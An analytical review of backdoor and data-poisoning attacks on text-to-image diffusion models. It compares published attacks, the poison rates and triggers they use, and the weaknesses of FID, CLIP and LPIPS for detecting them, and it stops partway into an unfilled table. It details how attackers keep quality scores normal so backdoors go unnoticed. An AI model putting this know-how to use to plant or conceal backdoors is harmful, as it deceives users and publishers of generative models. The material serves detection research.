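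A larger test makes the average score more precise but doesn't make the fall in that score any bigger. The next table uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.03 for the scores of individual pictures.

| General prompts in the test | Expected number near the target | Chance of having none | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.0042 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.0009 |
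| 10,000 | 50 | almost 0 | 0.0003 |

Even with 10,000 prompts, a fall of 0.0005 is less than two standard errors. Running both models with the same seeds would cancel out much of the variation between prompts, so the tester could detect a small fall. The tester would still have to look at the individual prompts to find where it came from.

Published tests are often smaller than this. Lin and colleagues' benchmark computes the clean CLIP score from 1,000 random MS-COCO prompts. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used 50 captions for the CLIP score and 10,000 for FID. They attacked Stable Diffusion 3, which has three text encoders, and found that altering one was enough to swap a dog for another object and altering two was enough to change the style, but reliably replacing the whole prompt required altering all three. The FID stayed between 24.3 and 26.0, compared with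 24.5 for the clean model.

Their clean CLIP scores, multiplied by 100, also barely changed, from 15.0 to between 14.8 and 15.7. But 15 is strangely low for a working model. Struppek and colleagues got 15.7 on the same scale when they compared pictures with an unrelated prompt. The score may therefore be a poor measure of whether the pictures matched their prompts. A test of 50 captions would also probably contain none near the target.

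*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tests a Cyrillic "о" in the word "of" on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 and on FLUX-1, another recent generator.

*Nightshade* (2023) gives a measured example of the same dilution. It describes an attack on training data in which altered pictures make a model learn the wrong meaning of a word such as "dog". The ordinary word triggers the failure, so the attack needs no secret trigger. The researchers poisoned one concept in the generator SDXL with 200 pictures and checked how often the model failed on 2,000 concepts.

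| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 96% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 94% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 79% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 36% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% |

The failure rate averaged over all 2,000 concepts is about 6.6%. The clean models in the study failed up to 8% of the time on a smaller set of concepts, so this average would not look unusual. But a user who asked for a puppy or a husky after someone had poisoned "dog" would notice the problem almost immediately. Chen and Zhu reproduced this attack with 100 mislabelled pet pictures and also found that CLIP scores fell on prompts near the target.

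### A backdoor in a single new token

An attacker can avoid most of this damage by leaving the encoder's weights unchanged. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses Textual Inversion, which people normally use to teach a generator about a particular object, such as their own dog. Textual Inversion adds a token to the model's vocabulary and trains only that token's list of numbers. Huang and colleagues trained tokens on the wrong object, so that a phrase such as "beautiful car" produced a particular dog.

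One test used ordinary prompts from the categories the backdoors were most likely to damage, such as cars, fridges and dogs. Across ten backdoored models, CLIP labelled 100 generated pictures for each category. On average, 99% to 100% of the pictures in each category were correct, compared with 94% to 100% for the clean model. The backdoored models' FIDs were also about the same as the clean model's with a new random seed.

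Chen and Zhu likewise found little damage when they used this method to plant a black-and-white backdoor. Most changes in CLIP score were close to zero, with a few larger falls. In principle there should be no change, because a prompt without the new token passes through the same network as before. The larger falls may therefore reflect noise in generating or scoring the pictures, which could also account for some of the outliers in their other experiments.

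The token method gives the attacker good utility, but it leaves a visible trace because it adds an entry to the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues point out that a user who doesn't know which entries are new would have to search tens of thousands of them. However, a user with the original vocabulary could compare the two lists.

### Testing around a suspected target

A tester who suspects a particular target can copy Chen and Zhu's design by writing prompts near that target and matched controls, then running both sets through the suspect model and a clean reference with the same seeds. If the effect is as large as the black-and-white one, about 70 independent prompts in each group would give an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, while a general test with 10,000 prompts could miss the same damage.

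The prompts should cover the target and similar concepts. Chen and Zhu found in a further experiment that embeddings of other birds drifted slightly more than those of lorikeets, the attacker's target. That experiment used an encoder for photographs.

Chen and Zhu knew the target because they had chosen it, but a user has to guess it. Testing many guesses produces false alarms. If a tester checks 100 harmless styles at the 5% significance level, about five will appear damaged by chance, so a suspicious result needs a second test with new prompts and seeds.

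Searching encoders for a backdoor can take less computation, because the drift score needs no pictures. A user with the clean encoder could compute the score for a long list of styles and objects, then generate pictures only for those with unusually high drift. Chen and Zhu's results make this plausible for styles, but it looks less promising for objects, since the drift for dog prompts was only 1.5 times that of the controls. High drift alone also doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, since an honest developer who fine-tuned an encoder on anime would cause drift around anime prompts too.

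Both methods need a clean reference model. If the publisher says the model uses a standard encoder, the reference is easy to get, and the user can first check whether the model's encoder file is identical to the standard one. If it is, the encoder has no added backdoor, although another part of the model still might. If the publisher says it retrained the encoder, the files will differ even without a backdoor, and the original is a less reliable guide to how the new one should behave.

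Chen and Zhu studied attacks on encoders and left open whether backdoors in the denoising network cause similar local damage. Huang and colleagues have some evidence that they can. In another version of their attack, they used DreamBooth, a personalization method that in their setup retrains the denoising network. On ordinary prompts, the share of correct pictures fell to between 6% and 43%, depending on the category. The damage spread well beyond the trigger and target. The five models with the trigger "[V] car", where "[V]" is a made-up word, made a recognisable fridge at most 40% of the time, and two never did. A user who asked such a model for a few everyday objects would soon notice a problem.

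## Poisoned training data alone: when the outputs can give the attack away

BadDiffusion and the text-encoder attacks assume that the attacker trains the model, and so can add a loss term that keeps ordinary pictures good. A weaker attacker can only slip pictures and captions into data that someone else will train on. That person uses the ordinary diffusion loss, which makes the network fit poisoned and clean examples alike and has no separate term to protect utility.

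This kind of access is cheap. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever takes over an address controls the picture behind it. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned pictures, at about $60.

### BadNets-style poisoning of a diffusion model

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked whether diffusion models are as easy to poison as the classifiers in BadNets. They chose one class as the target, added a trigger to some pictures from the other classes and gave those pictures the target's caption. For example, a picture of a church with a small black-and-white square added could get the caption "A photo of a garbage truck". They left the pictures of real garbage trucks unchanged.

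The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on two small sets of photographs, ImageNette (10 classes) and Caltech15 (15 classes), and trained a smaller model from scratch on CIFAR-10. The trigger was either the square or a faint Hello Kitty pattern.

"Trigger" has an unusual meaning here. In a classifier trained on the same data, a square in the input image would activate the backdoor. In the generator, an ordinary request for a garbage truck causes the square to appear in the output.

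Pan and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from that request after poisoning 10% of the data with the square. They used classifiers to sort the pictures into four groups:

- **G1 (54.0%)** had the trigger and showed the wrong object.
- **G2 (19.4%)** had the trigger and showed a garbage truck.
- **G3 (0.5%)** had no trigger but showed the wrong object.
- **G4 (26.1%)** were normal.

The split between G2 and G4 may not be accurate to the decimal places reported. As the paper describes it, the classifier used to detect triggers was trained on data that gave triggered images and genuine garbage trucks the same label, so it is unclear how the classifier told them apart.

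Nearly three quarters of the requests for a garbage truck went wrong, but the other prompts still worked. On those, the clean ImageNette model had an FID of 22.91, and the two poisoned models had FIDs of 22.88 and 22.94. On the other datasets, the poisoned models' scores ranged from 7% better than the clean model's to 2% worse. These scores exclude the prompt that fails. The BackdoorDM benchmark later recorded an FID of 105.20 for this kind of poisoning, so near-normal scores are not guaranteed.

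### How much the trigger is amplified

Pan and colleagues call the increase in triggers between the training data and the outputs trigger amplification. In the garbage truck example, 73.4% of the outputs had the trigger, compared with 10% of the training pictures. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the poisoned pictures all share one caption. The fairer baseline, which the researchers use in their charts, is the share of triggered pictures among the training pictures with the target caption:

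pₜ = p·Nₙ ÷ (p·Nₙ + Nₜ)

Here p is the poison rate, Nₙ is the number of pictures outside the target class and Nₜ is the number of genuine target pictures. With ten classes of equal size and a poison rate of 10%, the baseline is 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 47%. The last column below is calculated from this formula, with the ImageNette classes treated as equal in size.

| Dataset and poison rate | G1 | G2 | Outputs with trigger | Training baseline |
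|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% | 31% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% | 47% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% | 41% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% | 58% |

By this measure, the trigger is about 1.5 to 2.2 times as common in the outputs as in the matching training data. Most of the increase comes from G2, a combination that never occurred in training. On ImageNette, the model drew the wrong object only slightly more often than the training captions were wrong, but it also added the square to images that did look like garbage trucks.

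The relative size of the groups depends on the poison rate. At 1%, most triggered outputs show the right object, but at about 5% and above, most show the wrong one. Pan and colleagues call this shift a phase transition.

The guidance weight sets how strongly the prompt steers each denoising step. The main experiments used a weight of 5. Higher weights also produced more triggers, especially at a 10% poison rate, but the guidance weight mattered less than the poison rate. Higher weights probably had this effect in part because guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes a caption's pictures from the rest, and here only one caption's pictures had the trigger.

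### Finding the trigger in the outputs

If 73.4% of this model's garbage truck pictures contain the trigger, a tester who asks for three of them has a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who samples all ten ImageNette classes equally would find the trigger in about 7% of the pictures, nearly all of them from the same class. But the tester has to try the right prompt, and Stable Diffusion can draw thousands of subjects besides those ten.

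Pan and colleagues also tested whether automatic detectors work better on the outputs than on the training data. They applied three existing methods for finding poisoned pictures to both sets and measured the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned picture a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was higher on the outputs in all 54 comparisons. The gains averaged 0.06 and ranged from 0.001 to 0.252.

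The researchers attribute the improvement to the larger number of triggers. But AUROC does not depend on how common the poisoned pictures are, so the individual triggered pictures must also have become easier to distinguish from clean ones. Their plots for one detector do show the two groups further apart in the outputs.

This defence suits the person who trained the generator, because the detectors relied on a classifier trained on the same poisoned data. Someone who only downloads the generator would not usually have that data.

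### Training classifiers on the outputs

At low poison rates, the generator partly corrects the attacker's false labels. A G2 picture has the square, but it also shows a garbage truck and has the right caption, so a classifier trained on it should be less likely to treat the square as the sign of a garbage truck. Pan and colleagues tested this by training one classifier on the poisoned pictures and another on the same number of generated ones.

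| Dataset, trigger and poison rate | Attack success, original data | Attack success, generated data | Clean accuracy, original data | Clean accuracy, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square, 1% | 87.1% | 0.7% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| ImageNette, square, 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Caltech15, square, 1% | 95.5% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 90.7% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty, 1% | 83.0% | 47.7% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

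At a 1% poison rate, the attack success rate fell below 2% for all three triggers that Pan and colleagues tried on ImageNette, but only for the square trigger on Caltech15. They report the drop without this exception. Clean accuracy fell by 9 to 13 points on Caltech15. They describe the loss of clean accuracy as slight, but a loss that large would be too much for many users.

A poisoned generator is not always a safe source of training data. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a generator so that users will train classifiers on its images. The generator produces harmful samples of certain classes without any trigger, at a rate the attacker sets. Unlike the attacker in Pan and colleagues' experiments, this one controls the generator's training and can plan for this use.

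### A copyright attack with normal scores

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker with similar access but a different goal. The attacker owns the copyright to a picture and wants someone else's model to reproduce it, as evidence for a lawsuit. The trigger is a prompt that lists the picture's main elements, usually four or five. The poisoned pictures match their captions, and none closely resembles the copyrighted one.

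The researchers counted an output as a copy if a copy-detection model gave it a similarity score above 0.5. They targeted 20 pictures in each of two settings and generated 100 outputs per trigger prompt. At a 10% poison rate, 32.9% of the outputs were copies when the target was a Pokémon picture and 47.6% when it came from the image generator Midjourney. These rates are well below BadDiffusion's near-perfect reproduction of its targets, though one copy may be enough for a litigant.

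Wang and colleagues tested what they call trigger specificity by running ordinary prompts through the poisoned models and through models fine-tuned on clean data, a control missing from the published BadDiffusion tables. They computed FID and CLIP scores at five guidance weights from 1.5 to 8.5, using 1,000 random prompts for the Pokémon models, and averaged the results over the 20 attacks. The poisoned and clean models had similar scores throughout.

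Wang and colleagues define trigger specificity as producing the copyrighted picture only in response to the trigger, the second of the two meanings discussed earlier. A rare copy would barely change FID and CLIP scores. The researchers could have measured the false trigger rate directly by running their copy detector on ordinary prompts and on prompts that listed only some of the elements.

### Model strength and dataset size

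The paper's title refers to a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion at a 10% poison rate.

| Stable Diffusion version | Copies, Pokémon | Copies, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| 1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| 1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| 1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

Wang and colleagues argue that stronger models are better at combining elements from a prompt, which the attack requires. The rise from version 1.1 to 1.3 is large, but the last three versions are nearly level. All five are also stages of one model and differ mainly in training time, so the comparison gives little evidence about other designs.

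A later attack does not show the same pattern. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) poisoned three generators to make them add a logo to their pictures. FLUX, the newest, added it least often in both settings. They caution that the models differ in design and resolution, so this result doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' claim, but it is a reason not to treat the title as a general law.

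The copyright attack weakened as clean data increased. With about 118 poisoned pictures, the share of copies fell from 25.2% with 5,000 clean pictures to 1.1% with 60,000. The poison rate seems to matter more than the count, since 36 poisoned pictures at a rate of 0.36% gave 3.7% copies and 118 at a rate of 0.40% gave 4.6%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by contrast, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The attacks have different goals, so an estimate for one kind of model shouldn't be applied to the other.

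### Why one attack shows and the other does not

The two papers' utility scores are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on prompts unrelated to the target. The papers differ mainly in the prompt that activates the fault. In one it is a common request, for a garbage truck, while in the other it is a list of five elements from one particular picture, which few people would happen to write.

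Wang and colleagues' poisoned data also differed from Pan and colleagues' in having correct captions and no single mark across all the pictures. Pan and colleagues ran two further tests that help to separate the effects of these differences. When they changed captions without adding the square, the model drew wrong objects and no squares, so the wrong objects come from false captions. When they added the trigger but kept the captions correct, no output showed the wrong object, but the trigger was still amplified, so the visible mark comes from repetition.

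Control over the loss probably helps an attacker too. Pan and colleagues compared their method, which only poisons the data, with BadT2I, which changes the training loss and adds a trigger to the prompt. At a 10% poison rate, BadT2I put the attacker's mark in 38.4% of the outputs, with an FID of 13.2, while poisoning the data alone put it in 24.8%, with an FID of 14.9. The attacks differ in more than the loss, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

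### Logos, biases and spreading damage

Jang and colleagues' logo attack uses correct captions and needs no trigger. In their main experiment, the logo appeared in 10.5% of ordinary outputs at a 25% poison rate and in 45.0% when every training picture had it. The logo was less common in the outputs than in the training data, so amplification does not always occur. In this attack, the logo was spread over all the captions instead of being tied to one.

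The logos barely changed the CLIP score, which was 0.313 after training on the poisoned data and 0.314 after training on the original data. Jang and colleagues found that filters that check training pictures one at a time also miss the logos, while GPT-4o could spot the repeated logo when it was given several pictures together. Models trained on the poisoned generator's outputs also learned to add the logo, so generated pictures can pass on a mark even where they correct false labels.

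Backdoors that add a bias can be hard to see in a single picture. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) used pairs of ordinary words as triggers and measured how often the target appeared when the prompt contained neither word, one word or both. They also ran a clean model on the same prompts. Each cell below gives the backdoored model's rate first and the clean model's second.

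| Trigger words and target | Neither word | One word | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "president" and "writing": bald man in a red tie | 0% / 0% | 9.8% / 4.4% | 64.6% / 12.0% |
| "professor" and "cinematic": female professor | 7.0% / 6.4% | 48.8% / 15.3% | 68.5% / 8.6% |
| "Einstein" and "writing": top hat | 4.5% / 3.5% | 9.9% / 6.6% | 47.4% / 6.9% |

The backdoored and clean models both had CLIP scores of about 20, and their scores never differed by more than 0.1. The false triggers were easier to find. Prompts with just one of the professor words produced the target in nearly half the pictures, about three times the clean model's rate, even though the attacker had added clean examples with only one trigger word, which partly serve the purpose of a utility loss.

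Poisoning can also affect prompts the attacker did not choose. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues used poisoning to make harmless prompts produce unsafe images. They found that the effect spread to other prompts, which made the attack less stealthy. They identify similarity between concepts as an important cause, which is consistent with the damage Nightshade did to prompts for concepts similar to "dog".

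Some claims of preserved utility lack a baseline. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned ControlNet, an add-on that steers Stable Diffusion with a guide image, such as an outline. With ten poisoned examples among 1,000, the attack succeeded 64% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset and model. They conclude that pictures from clean inputs are numerically indistinguishable from an unpoisoned model's, but they compare only models with 1%, 5% and 10% poison. Scores on clean inputs are fairly stable across those rates, but without scores from an unpoisoned model, they don't show how much the first 1% lowered quality.

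## Nine attacks measured by one benchmark

Researchers who publish an attack usually choose their own data, target, sampler and baseline, so scores in two papers can differ for reasons unrelated to the attacks. BackdoorDM, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, is meant to remove those differences by running nine attacks on diffusion models in the same way. The scores below come from the first version of the paper, dated February 2025. A revised version followed in July and later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

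Four of the nine attacks can put their trigger in the starting noise: BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, InviBackdoor and VillanDiffusion. VillanDiffusion can also put it in a caption. The other five attack text-to-image models: Rickrolling, BadT2I, EvilEdit, the personalization attacks of Huang and colleagues, and BiBadDiff, the data poisoning attack of Pan and colleagues.

### One objective and five kinds of target

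Lin and colleagues describe all these attacks with a single objective, which the attacker wants to make as small as possible:

objective = backdoor term + utility term

The backdoor term is small when the model turns a triggered input into the target. The utility term is small when the backdoored model and a clean model make the same picture from the same clean prompt and noise.

The objective describes what an attacker wants, which may differ from what the attack's training minimises. BadDiffusion's two losses correspond fairly closely to the objective's two terms, but Rickrolling trains only on embeddings, and BiBadDiff's training includes neither term as such.

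The benchmark's five kinds of target need different scores because they preserve different parts of the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog on a beach:

| Target | Picture the attacker wants | What should survive from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | One chosen picture | Nothing |
| Patch | A dog on a beach, with a mark pasted on | The dog and the beach |
| Extra object | A dog and a kite on a beach | The dog and the beach |
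| Swapped object | A cat on a beach | The beach |
| Style | A dog on a beach, as an oil painting | The dog and the beach |

When the target is a fixed image, MSE is a sufficient measure. For the other targets, an evaluator has to check both that the attacker's change appeared and that the image still matches the rest of the prompt. An ordinary attack success rate measures only the attacker's change. With a classifier that tells cats from dogs, a cat on a sofa would count as a success even though the prompt asked for a beach.

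### Asking GPT-4o about each picture

Lin and colleagues scored both parts by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, answer questions about each picture. Its answers about the target give the attack success rate, and those about the rest of the prompt give the preservation success rate, which measures how well the backdoored generator keeps the other content when the prompt contains the trigger.

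Suppose a user asks for a dog with a red ball on a beach at sunset, and the trigger should turn the dog into a cat. The evaluator checks the picture separately for a cat, a red ball, a beach and a sunset.

| Picture | Cat? | Red ball? | Beach? | Sunset? | Attack succeeded | Details preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with a red ball on a beach at sunset | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
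| Cat on a beach at noon | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Cat on a sofa | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Dog with a red ball on a beach at sunset | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |

The attack success rate over these four pictures is 75%. If each question counts equally, the preservation rate is 7 out of 12, or 58%.

The dog in the last row gets a perfect preservation score because the backdoor did nothing. A high preservation rate can therefore mean that the attack failed, so readers need both rates. The four questions also can't distinguish a swap from an addition, because a picture with both a cat and a dog would get the same answers as one with only the cat. Adding a fifth question about the dog would distinguish the two cases.

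Preservation rates also need to be compared with a clean model's, because clean models sometimes omit details. Suppose a clean model includes each of the three details 90% of the time, and the omissions are independent. Its preservation rate is 90% if each question counts separately, but 73% if a picture has to contain all three details to count. A backdoored model that scores 73% on the stricter test may therefore preserve details as well as the clean model does.

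The judge also makes mistakes. It may miss a small ball or take an orange sky for a sunset. Asking the judge the same questions about a clean model's pictures would show how many points these mistakes take off the score. A laboratory that repeats the test with a newer judge should also use that judge to rescore the old pictures. Otherwise, a difference between judges could be mistaken for a difference between attacks.

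### Replacing a dog with a cat

For the backdoor that replaces a dog with a cat, two of the attacks in Lin and colleagues' benchmark have almost opposite profiles:

| Attack | Attack success | Preservation | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 5.5% | 19.25 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17.67 |

Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder, nearly always produced the cat and nearly always left out the rest of the prompt. EvilEdit, which directly edits a small part of the denoising network's weights, produced the cat much less often but usually included the rest.

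Rickrolling ranks well ahead of EvilEdit on attack success alone, but the ranking reverses if success means a cat in the scene that the user asked for. If both percentages are shares of the same triggered pictures, at most 5.5% of Rickrolling's pictures can have both the cat and the rest of the prompt, since no more than 5.5% kept the rest. For EvilEdit, the share with both is between 46.4% (61.1 + 85.3 − 100) and 61.1%.

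The same arithmetic shows that EvilEdit usually preserved the rest of the prompt when its backdoor worked. Even if every failed swap kept the whole prompt, at least 76% (46.4 ÷ 61.1) of the successful swaps must have kept the rest of it.

This is a trade-off within specificity, because both rates describe what happens when the trigger is present. Utility barely differs, with FIDs 1.6 points apart. The FIDs come from clean prompts, so they couldn't have shown the difference in those rates.

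Rickrolling's low preservation isn't necessarily a fault from the attacker's point of view, because one version of the attack aims to replace the entire prompt with the attacker's own. Anyone comparing attacks should first decide whether the rest of the prompt is supposed to survive.

### Two attacks with poor clean scores

Several attacks leave FID almost unchanged, but the benchmark also contains two very high scores. InviBackdoor, whose trigger is a faint pattern in the noise, had an FID of 58.19 on CIFAR-10, and BiBadDiff had an FID of 105.20. Anyone checking quality who knew the usual FID range for a clean model would probably reject both.

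InviBackdoor's inventors got very different results. Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, reported these scores:

| Data and trigger | Clean FID | Backdoored FID | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same trigger each time | 12.80 | 11.76 | 0.0031 |
| CIFAR-10, trigger varies with each sample | 12.80 | 12.86 | 0.00002 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, same trigger each time | 12.39 | 11.19 | 0.0046 |

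The benchmark's score for CIFAR-10 is about 45 points above this clean baseline. Some known differences between the two tests can account for only a small part of that:

- **Number of pictures.** Li and colleagues computed FID from about 50,000 pictures, and the benchmark used 10,000. The bias in FID shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of pictures grows. The public model in the BadDiffusion experiments scored 34.62 on 2,048 pictures and 14.83 on 10,000, which implies a bias of about 51,000 ÷ n for n pictures. That is 5 points at 10,000 and 1 point at 50,000, so the smaller sample would add about four points.
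- **Target.** The benchmark used a picture of a cat, and the results in the table for CIFAR-10 used the hat. But Li and colleagues also tested the cat at four trigger strengths and got FIDs between 12.56 and 12.93.
- **Poison rate.** The benchmark used 10%, twice the rate in the CIFAR-10 results above. Li and colleagues found that FID rose with the poison rate but was still comparable to the clean model's at 50%.

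Differences in training probably explain most of the remaining gap of roughly 40 points. Li and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models from scratch for 400 epochs, which took about three days on one graphics processor. Their scores are plausible for that much training. Chou and colleagues also trained a BadDiffusion hat model from scratch for 400 epochs, at a 5% poison rate. Its FID was 18.01 on 10,000 pictures, or about 14 after subtracting the four points for sample size.

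When Lin and colleagues applied a defence meant to remove the backdoor from the InviBackdoor model, its FID fell by 39.26 points to about 18.9, close to the 18.21 they recorded for BadDiffusion. Most of the damage was therefore reversible. This would fit either a model that had not finished learning to make ordinary pictures or a backdoor that was interfering with them.

The inventors' score shows what the attack can do when people who know it well train the model for as long as it needs, while the benchmark's score shows what another team got with a common set-up. An attacker can keep adjusting the training until the clean scores look normal, so the better score is the safer guide to the threat. The benchmark's score is more useful for judging a claim that an attack reliably preserves utility.

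Pan and colleagues had also reported much better scores for BiBadDiff than the benchmark did. On the prompts that still worked, their poisoned ImageNette models had almost the same FID as a clean model fine-tuned on the same photographs without the poison. The benchmark has no such control, so its score of 105.20 could reflect the poison, the fine-tuning or the choice of test prompts.

### Why FIDs from different papers don't match

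None of the benchmark's result tables includes a clean model. Readers can use the scores to rank the attacks that Lin and colleagues ran on the same task, but not to tell how much any attack reduced the model's utility. EvilEdit's score of 17.67 might be worse than a clean model's, the same or better.

Three papers have measured Rickrolling on text-to-image models, and their results show why taking a clean score from another paper is a mistake. One of them, *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), introduced an attack called SemBD and compared it with six others.

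| Paper | Pictures per score | Clean FID | Rickrolling FID | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | 10,000 | 17.05 | 17.54 | 2.9% worse |
| Lin and colleagues | 10,000 | – | 19.25 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 5,000 | 24.49 | 24.81 | 1.3% worse |

In each of the two papers that tested a clean model, the attack changed FID by less than half a point, but FID for the same attack varies by more than seven points between papers. Comparing the benchmark's 17.67 for EvilEdit with the clean model's 24.49 in the SemBD paper would suggest that the attack improves FID by 28%, while comparing it with the clean model's 17.05 in the Rickrolling paper would suggest that it makes FID 4% worse. The SemBD paper, which tested EvilEdit and a clean model in the same way, shows a 1% improvement.

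Sample size probably explains much of the gap between 17 and 24. If the bias for these pictures is similar to the estimate for CIFAR-10, using 5,000 pictures instead of 10,000 adds about five points. The two papers also used different models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the Rickrolling paper and 1.5 in the SemBD paper, and different selections of captions.

The sampler also affects FID. When Lin and colleagues changed only the sampler, BadDiffusion's FID fell from 18.21 to 14.46. This 3.75-point drop is more than twice the gap between Rickrolling and EvilEdit.

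The training also differed, since Chou and colleagues mostly fine-tuned a finished model, whereas Li and colleagues trained from scratch. Even without a backdoor, FIDs on CIFAR-10 range from Ho and colleagues' 3.17 to 14.83 for the public model in the BadDiffusion experiments. Most changes that researchers attribute to backdoors are smaller than the differences between these baselines.

The task and the reference pictures can greatly change the FID. Li and colleagues also tested models that fill in a masked part of a photograph, and got an FID of 1.00 for the clean model and 1.01 for the backdoored one. Much of each output is the original photograph, so a low score is easy to get. *Beyond the False Trade-off* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the backdoored models' pictures with those of the same models before the attack and reported FIDs from about 157 to 417. The 157 came from a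 model whose trigger never worked, so a score in the hundreds on that test doesn't by itself indicate a successful backdoor.

Specificity scores have similar problems. EvilEdit succeeded 61.1% of the time on the benchmark's swap of a dog for a cat and 100% of the time in the SemBD paper. Different prompts, targets or judges could explain the difference. In some of their tests, Lu and colleagues counted a success when the embedding of a triggered prompt was close enough to the embedding of the target, without generating an image.

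Poison rates aren't always comparable either. In BadDiffusion, the rate is the share of training pictures that are poisoned. In *How to Backdoor Consistency Models?*, it is the share of training time spent on the backdoor, and the model can still learn from the whole clean dataset the rest of the time. FID in that paper rose by about 20% at a rate of 40%. The researchers considered this a significant loss and didn't record FID at higher rates.

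That paper also computed each MSE from only 64 pictures, which is enough to show that a trigger usually works but not that it always does. If one triggered picture in 100 failed, a batch of 64 would contain no failures about 53% of the time.

### Normal averages, different pictures

The SemBD paper provides a baseline that the benchmark lacks, a clean model tested under the same protocol as the backdoored ones. Chen and colleagues prompted a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and seven backdoored versions with 5,000 captions from MS-COCO. The CLIP scores here are for clean prompts, on a scale where 100 would be a perfect match.

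| Model | Attack success | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 24.49 | 26.44 | 0.00 |
| VillanDiffusion | 90.8% | 24.48 | 26.45 | 0.67 |
| Personalization | 74.5% | 24.43 | 25.15 | 0.47 |
| Rickrolling | 97.6% | 24.81 | 26.92 | 0.18 |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 24.21 | 26.82 | 0.19 |
| BadT2I | 53.6% | 24.43 | 27.09 | 0.23 |
| IBA | 66.2% | 48.70 | 15.85 | 0.55 |
| SemBD | 100% | 23.83 | 25.32 | 0.33 |

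LPIPS measures how different two pictures look by running both through an image-recognition network and comparing the features the network detects. Identical pictures score zero. In this table, LPIPS compares each model's pictures with the clean model's, so the clean model scores exactly zero. This comparison makes LPIPS much closer than FID to the utility term in Lin and colleagues' objective.

VillanDiffusion's FID and CLIP score are each within 0.01 of the clean model's, so a check of average quality would not detect the backdoor. But its LPIPS of 0.67 is the highest in the table. Given the same caption, the backdoored model typically makes a picture that looks quite different from the clean model's, though it is just as realistic and fits the caption just as well.

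That is a large loss of utility for a user who relies on a particular seed and prompt to reproduce a particular picture, but no loss for one who just wants good pictures. A user who has the clean model could notice the change by running both models with the same seeds. This wouldn't prove that there was a backdoor, because fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes the pictures, and the table has no model fine-tuned that way for comparison.

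FID and CLIP score also rank the attacks differently. SemBD has the best FID in the table, but its CLIP score is 1.1 points below the clean model's. BadT2I, which retrains the denoising network, has the highest CLIP score and the lowest attack success. Six of the seven attacks have an FID within 3% of the clean model's, so FID doesn't show which triggers work well.

The exception is IBA, an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger and alters the text encoder. Its FID is about twice the clean model's. Its CLIP score of 15.85 is about what Struppek and colleagues got for an unrelated prompt, so many of its pictures probably had little to do with their captions. Unlike the benchmark's two poor scores, this one was reported with a clean baseline. But a rival team ran the test, and the example of InviBackdoor is a reason not to assume that this is the best IBA can do.

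### How much of the trigger is enough

All the attack success rates so far were measured on prompts that contain the full trigger. Chen and colleagues also measured the false trigger rate on prompts with only part of the trigger or none. They call this trigger specificity, using the word in its other sense.

SemBD's trigger is a meaning instead of a particular word. It combines a subject, an action, an object and a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Rewording the trigger still activates the backdoor, and the attack worked on all 100 paraphrases in the main test. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the meaning and counted how often the backdoor still activated in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. The similarity columns give the average CLIP similarity between each kind of prompt and the full trigger.

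| Prompt | Similarity, SD 1.5 | False triggers, SD 1.5 | Similarity, SDXL | False triggers, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
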